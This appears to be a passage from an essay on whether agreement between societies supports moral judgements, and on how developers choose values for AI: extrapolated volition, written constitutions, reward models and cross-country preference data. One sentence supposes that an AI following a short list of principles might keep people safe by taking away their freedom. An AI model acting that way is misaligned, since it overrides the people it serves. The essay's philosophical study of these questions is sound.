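Societies also copy each other and descend from common ancestors, so they may not be independent cases. If ten neighbouring peoples all learned a custom from one conqueror, they are more like one case than ten. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 against an anthropologist who had counted customs across several hundred peoples.

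If 60 independent, randomly chosen societies all approve of returning favours, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5 per cent of all societies do not. If copying and common descent leave only 20 independent cases among the 60, that limit rises to about 14 per cent. Alfano's larger number of societies adds less evidence than it seems to if many of the added societies are closely related to those already on the list. The values also appeared in every region, which is stronger evidence because peoples on different continents have had less chance to copy one another.

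Awad's result survives the objection more easily. Three dilemmas can be ranked in six orders. Suppose the 42 countries are so closely connected that they amount to only five independent cases, and that every order was equally likely in each. The chance that the other four would match the first is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, so coincidence is not a serious explanation of the shared order. But many of the people who answered online also watch the same films and use the same websites, which could have spread some moral attitudes across all 42 countries.

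Galton's problem matters less to someone who only wants to know what is common now. If every people had learned to praise generosity from one ancient tribe, praise of generosity would still be universal. But it would be wrong to infer that each people had discovered independently that generosity is good, or that humans would praise it however they were raised. The first inference matters most to anyone who wants to know whether agreement gives a moral judgement any authority.

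### What agreement is evidence for

If Amir and Firestone are right, the Müller-Lyer illusion shows that people everywhere can agree and be wrong. Moral agreement might come from a similar error that all human minds share. A good candidate is the objection to using one's own muscles to put someone in the path of a trolley. Bago and colleagues found this objection in every group of countries they studied, yet it would hardly matter to the victim whether someone put him there by hand or with a lever.

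The strongest argument that agreement is still some evidence starts from the differences between peoples in religion, rulers and ways of making a living. If moral beliefs came only from local custom, one would expect them to differ as well. When peoples agree anyway, something they share must explain it. One thing they share is experience of what happens when people keep or break certain rules. If nobody in a village returns favours, for example, people soon stop lending their ploughs. If peoples on several continents have lived with such results for many generations and still think it good to return favours, that is a reason to believe that the practice benefits those who take part in it. Most moral theories give at least some weight to such benefits.

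How strongly agreement between societies supports a moral judgement depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose that a moral question has two possible answers, which we consider equally likely at the start, and that each society has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If ten societies reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But if a bias common to all human minds would have led them to that answer whether or not it was right, the odds remain 1 to 1. Comparing more societies can therefore help to rule out local prejudice, but not a bias that everyone shares.

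People may also appear to agree because those who suffer from a rule have no say in it. For much of history, many societies with little or no contact accepted slavery, and an ethnographer who asked the masters could have recorded it as a common value. The enslaved had just as much experience of the practice and would often have given a different answer. The same doubt applies to deference to superiors, which is on Curry's list. Agreement that deference is good would be better evidence if the people who have to defer also said so when their superiors could not hear them.

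## Whose minds are used to specify human values for AI

Anyone who decides how an AI system should answer moral questions can easily make the same argument from their own mind to everyone else's. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she may go on holiday while her friend is ill. If the developer trained the system to give the answer that seemed right to him, his conscience would become the standard for everyone who asked.

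The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that people also project their own minds onto machines. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he uses the argument that complex mental mechanisms must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. He adds that people take these mechanisms for granted and don't ask whether a stranger is capable of joy, just as they don't check a room for oxygen before walking in. This habit works well with people, but it misleads us about minds that did not evolve as ours did. His example is the film robot that stays calm until the stress becomes too much, then gets angry and makes the matching human face.

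One reader, Z. M. Davis, expected the essay to lead to an argument for a morality shared by all humans, and objected in advance. If a moral view were contrary to human nature, he wrote, no human could hold it, so what everyone has in common cannot show that anyone's view is wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he was not leading up to that argument. Another essay on the same site, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, questions the psychological unity itself. It draws on Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who agree that people have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations, but think that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

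Davis is right about the views people hold now. But people with similar minds might agree if they knew more, and in that case some of them are mistaken by their own standards. Yudkowsky had already based a proposal for AI on this possibility.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so someone who knows this and hands Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

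The same reasoning can apply to moral choices. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he became the person he wants to be.

To "extrapolate" people's volitions, the AI would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky intended this form of government to be temporary. Its first task would be to find out what this improved humanity would want to replace it with.

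This makes everyone a kind of ideal observer, including Ruth, whose improved self would have the same standing as Martin's. In Michael Smith's account, her improved self could only advise her, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would act on what it thought her improved self wanted. Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to run other people's lives for their own good.

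### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky expected people to disagree and the AI to be unsure what they would want. He describes the difficulties with three terms:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Ruth might come to value friendship for its own sake or to despise it, depending on whom she happens to meet.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Ruth might resent visitors when they come and complain of neglect when they don't.
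- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she could not understand it at all.

Wishes have *coherence* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. Yudkowsky says that a slight, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose that out of 100 people, 60 want something with a strength of 1, which the AI halves because their preference is muddled, and 10 oppose it with a strength of 5. The totals would be 30 for and 50 against.

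This sum requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes. Yudkowsky would give a wish more weight when people support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Martin feels strongly about his friends and Ruth doesn't, so his wishes about friendship would count for more than hers unless her philosophy made up the difference. The warm judge would likewise have an advantage over the cool one when choosing between the night nurse and the festival. Giving each person the same weight would remove that advantage, but then 60 people with a mild preference could override 10 who cared desperately.

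The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem unsolved, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

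He called the three quantities "ad hoc", and while writing the essay he began to doubt that the rules about coherence belonged in the AI's starting design. If the AI had to compromise between people's wishes from the beginning, people who wanted a different rule would have to compromise about that too, and might never replace the original rule.

Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends that the AI not interfere where people would disagree. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would still want different pizza toppings, so it should leave those choices alone. If extrapolation seemed to show that people did not share even the wish to survive, that would suggest a fault in the method, according to Arbital.

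That advice is sensible for pizza but less useful to a parish that can afford only the nurse or the festival, because doing nothing leaves the man in pain and the villagers without their festival. An AI in charge of the budget would need a way to settle disagreements it could not leave alone.

### Who gets a say

Yudkowsky says programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. To show why they should accept this, he imagines that members of al-Qaeda are building the AI and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong, and he asks what advice he would give them. They would refuse to follow his own principles. They might accept advice to distrust their present opinions, extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and include everyone in the world in that extrapolation. They would want him to do the same, so he follows this advice himself.

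The argument is attractive because it does not assume that either side is right. But as Yudkowsky admits, it can persuade only people who think they might be wrong, so it won't persuade someone who simply wants to own the world.

Arbital compares the proposal to an agreement between two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both scientists believe the electron has one mass, whereas Martin and Ruth may not believe there is one right amount of concern for a friend.

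People who accept the proposal still have to decide whom it includes. The version on Arbital would extrapolate all living people, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. If people would care about animals after thinking it over, they could use their own influence to protect them. A commenter on the page objects that this choice is not obvious. Someone rich might want to weight people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and so would be a poor way to avoid conflict with them.

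Yudkowsky wanted a proposal that was both fair and unlikely to start a fight, but these aims may conflict. Powerful people may not accept equal weights, even if equal weights are fair, and a weighting they would accept might leave out nearly everything the tribes wanted.

Most people's improved selves might also want something terrible. Yudkowsky imagined that 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80 per cent lose nothing by it. He did not rule this out, but he refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The only safeguard he would consider was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the result and approve or reject it.

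Arbital gives the check to the people who contributed to the project, whose own extrapolated volitions could reject everyone else's. If they did, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out the parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and the AI would shut down if they still refused. This brings back qualified judges in two ways, because it gives one group a veto and excludes some people's wishes for lack of benevolence, which might include many of Ruth's if she is right about herself.

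Protecting minorities with strong wishes is risky too. Arbital originally suggested a kind of parliament, in which a small group that cared intensely about animals could use most of its influence to protect them. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of this. Suppose that everyone bargains in the knowledge that, if the talks fail, a lottery will make one person dictator. Of every 100 people, 99 would create a heaven worth 1 to each of them, and one would create a hell for the others worth −100. For the 99, the lottery is worth

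0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be better off with nothing, which is worth 0. The one cruel person in 100 could therefore demand that the other 99 give up the whole future in exchange for not being tortured. How strongly someone wishes to hurt people is a poor guide to how much influence that wish should have.

### Why different people might not converge

Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because they have the facts wrong or have reasoned badly, and extrapolation would correct both. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while love adds up. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Mutual hatreds cancel, but if two large nations both hate a small one, their hatreds add up just as love does.

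Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that present agreement is a poor guide to what people would think after long reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what one wants matters will both want to cure malaria. If they could redesign human life, the first might choose constant bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, and the second might consider this a disaster.

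Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who walk ten metres in different directions from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. So far, people have done very little moral reflection. An AI adviser could help them avoid mistakes of fact and logic, but they would still start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, including whether to give up an intuition for the sake of a simpler theory.

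Two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences have the most of it. Some people would not want to follow their improved selves at all. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after a thousand years of ethical reflection he would give the money to strangers, but still buy the present.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would choose the same ideal future, Forethought's main concern, but weaker reasons to doubt that people would agree on more modest aims. People who disagree deeply about the best possible life can still agree that nobody should die of malaria. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to provide something like emergency first aid and leave the rest to them.

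Forethought puts more hope in trade than in agreement. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar utopia and a few wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the first group could have our galaxy and the second could have all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. But this works only if neither group minds what the other does with its share. If one group wanted to create beings and torture them, giving it a distant galaxy would not satisfy anyone who cared about the victims.

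Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) finds a similar difficulty within a single person. Carlsmith thinks human values are a jumble, and that a person might sort them out differently depending on what they read or experienced first. If this is right, an AI can't simply read a person's values from their head and then supply the missing facts.

One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Martin would come to agree with Ruth if he read it. Today he would call this brainwashing, but afterwards he would say that the book had opened his eyes. To work out what Martin would think if he knew more, an AI would first have to decide whether the better-informed Martin has read the book.

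Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure. The first gives Martin all the facts, but facts alone don't determine how he should weigh one intuition against another. The second relies on how Martin now wants to reflect, but his wishes may conflict, and he might later regret the method he chose. The third relies on how his improved self would want him to reflect. This is circular, and a brainwashed Martin would probably approve of the brainwashing.

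Yudkowsky says that an AI can't define "wiser" by asking what a person would mean by the word if he were wiser, because the definition would be circular. It can instead ask what he would mean if he knew more and thought faster, let that improved self redefine the word, and continue from there. But the first step depends on the person's present mind, so two people who start with different ideas of wisdom may also end up with different ideas of it.

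Carlsmith still sees some use in the exercise. Very few of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, for example, and where most of them agree, he might reasonably trust them over himself. Where they disagree, he thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to. A developer using this method on behalf of millions of people would have to make that choice for them.

### Documents written by developers

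Nobody can yet extrapolate the volition of one person, let alone of humanity, and Arbital warns against trying it with the first advanced AI. Developers therefore have to use simpler methods. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that they need fair procedures for choosing an AI system's values, because people disagree about which values are right. On this view, a developer who is sure of his own morality still owes the system's users a reason to accept it as the standard.

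The most direct method is to write the values down in a document, which the developer may call a constitution or a model specification. This makes the developer's judgement the standard. The developer may consult other people, but still decides whom to ask and what to do with their answers. An advantage of such a document is that critics can read it. For example, if it includes an instruction that the chatbot should encourage Ruth to look after her friend, Ruth can read that instruction and dispute it.

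Yudkowsky objected strongly to giving an AI a short list of principles. He thought humans have hundreds of drives, and that a list of ten would leave out most of them. An AI that followed such a list might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He also said the Ten Commandments make sense only to someone who is already human, because the reader has to supply everything the commandments don't mention.

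He was writing about a mind built from nothing. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them principles, so they can often interpret a rule roughly as a person would. This makes his objection less serious for them, but it also means their interpretations depend on the judgement of the people who wrote that text. If most of those writers were like Martin, the model may interpret "be a good friend" as he does, and neither Ruth nor the developer will find that interpretation in the document.

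### Pooling the judgements of raters

Developers can also pay people to compare answers and train the system to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose 100 raters see two answers to Ruth's question. Answer A tells her to stay with her friend, and answer B tells her she may go. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B.

A common way to pool such ratings is to train a second program, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score. The difference between the scores, *d*, should predict how often people prefer A:

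share who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

For a share of 0.6, *d* is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The reward model's scores reflect the split between the raters quite accurately. But the developer then trains the chatbot to get high scores, and A scores higher whether the person asking is like Martin or Ruth. A chatbot that only maximised its score would give answer A every time.

Developers usually soften this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A, and the chatbot began by giving each answer half the time. After training, the odds of it giving answer A are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 1, it gives answer A 60 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time.

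Copying the raters' split would not satisfy more people, however. Suppose that the users divide in the same way as the raters.

| What the chatbot does | Users in 100 who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|
| It always gives answer A | 60 |
| It gives A 60 per cent of the time, at random | 52 |
| It learns which answer each user prefers and gives that one | 100 |

The second figure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The third method looks best in the table, but it only gives people answers they already agree with. If Ruth's friend would be in danger without her, pleasing Ruth is the wrong aim. The developer needs a view about which questions are matters of taste, and the ratings don't provide one.

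The single score also leaves out how strongly people feel. It would be the same if the 60 who chose answer A hardly cared and the 40 who didn't thought it was cruel to exhausted carers. It would also be the same if nobody had a settled view and each rater would choose A on six days out of ten. When each rater answers only once, the developer can't tell whether the raters disagree with each other or are each undecided.

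For the same reason, it is hard to say whose views the finished chatbot reflects. A researcher could ask it survey questions and compare its answers with those of different groups. In this example, it would seem to agree completely with 60 of the raters and not at all with the other 40, although it learned from all of them. It would not resemble the raters as a whole either, because it would always give the majority's answer.

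### Asking people in more countries

Paid raters may also differ from the people who will use the system. The PRISM dataset (2024) and the Community Alignment dataset (2025) address this by including preferences from people in several countries, much as psychologists have tried to study people other than Western students.

The choice of countries can reverse the result. Suppose that 60 of the 100 raters came from a country where 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and 40 came from a country where only 30 per cent do. Answer A would get 48 + 12 = 60 votes. But if the second country has three times as many people as the first, only (80 + 3 × 30)/4 = 42.5 per cent of the two populations combined prefer A. A developer who weighted the raters by population would train the chatbot to give answer B.

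He could also give each country an equal vote, in which case A would win with 55 per cent. Better samples would let him measure accurately what people in each country prefer, but he would still have to choose whether to give equal weight to people or to countries. With either weighting, a single reward would favour one answer for everyone in both countries.

These datasets describe which answers people prefer when they compare them. That is valuable evidence, and a developer who ignored it would be more likely to assume that most people share his own reaction. But if 57.5 per cent of people would tell Ruth to go on holiday, that does not show that it is morally acceptable for her to go. The developer needs a further premise to give the result authority, perhaps Gabriel's idea that people who disagree should settle the matter by a fair procedure. Martin could then accept answer B as the chatbot's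 policy and still think it bad advice, just as a voter can accept a government he voted against.

### Asking which values are wiser

In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord and his colleagues proposed a method that collects more than preferences. Participants judge which of two values is wiser, and the researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph". This is closer to Mill's test of the higher pleasures than to an ordinary poll. If many people judged caring for a friend for her own sake to be a wiser form of loyalty than keeping a useful friendship, the first would rank higher in the graph, even if the second were more common.

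The method is therefore meant to have an authority that a count of preferences lacks, but its evidence is still a description of what the participants consider wiser. Martin would accept the result as a discovery about friendship. Ruth could answer that warm people admire warmth, and that asking them to call it wisdom does not make it wisdom. She would have more reason to trust participants who, like Mill's judges, had experienced both alternatives, having been warm at some times and cold at others.

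Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving wiser people more influence, because it would take influence away from everyone else and somebody would have to decide who was wise. The moral graph partly avoids these problems by having participants rank values instead of people, but the researchers still choose the participants.

Yudkowsky said that his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, has "no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He thought an AI that roughly reflected humanity would be useful, and described building one as just his "attempt not to be a jerk".
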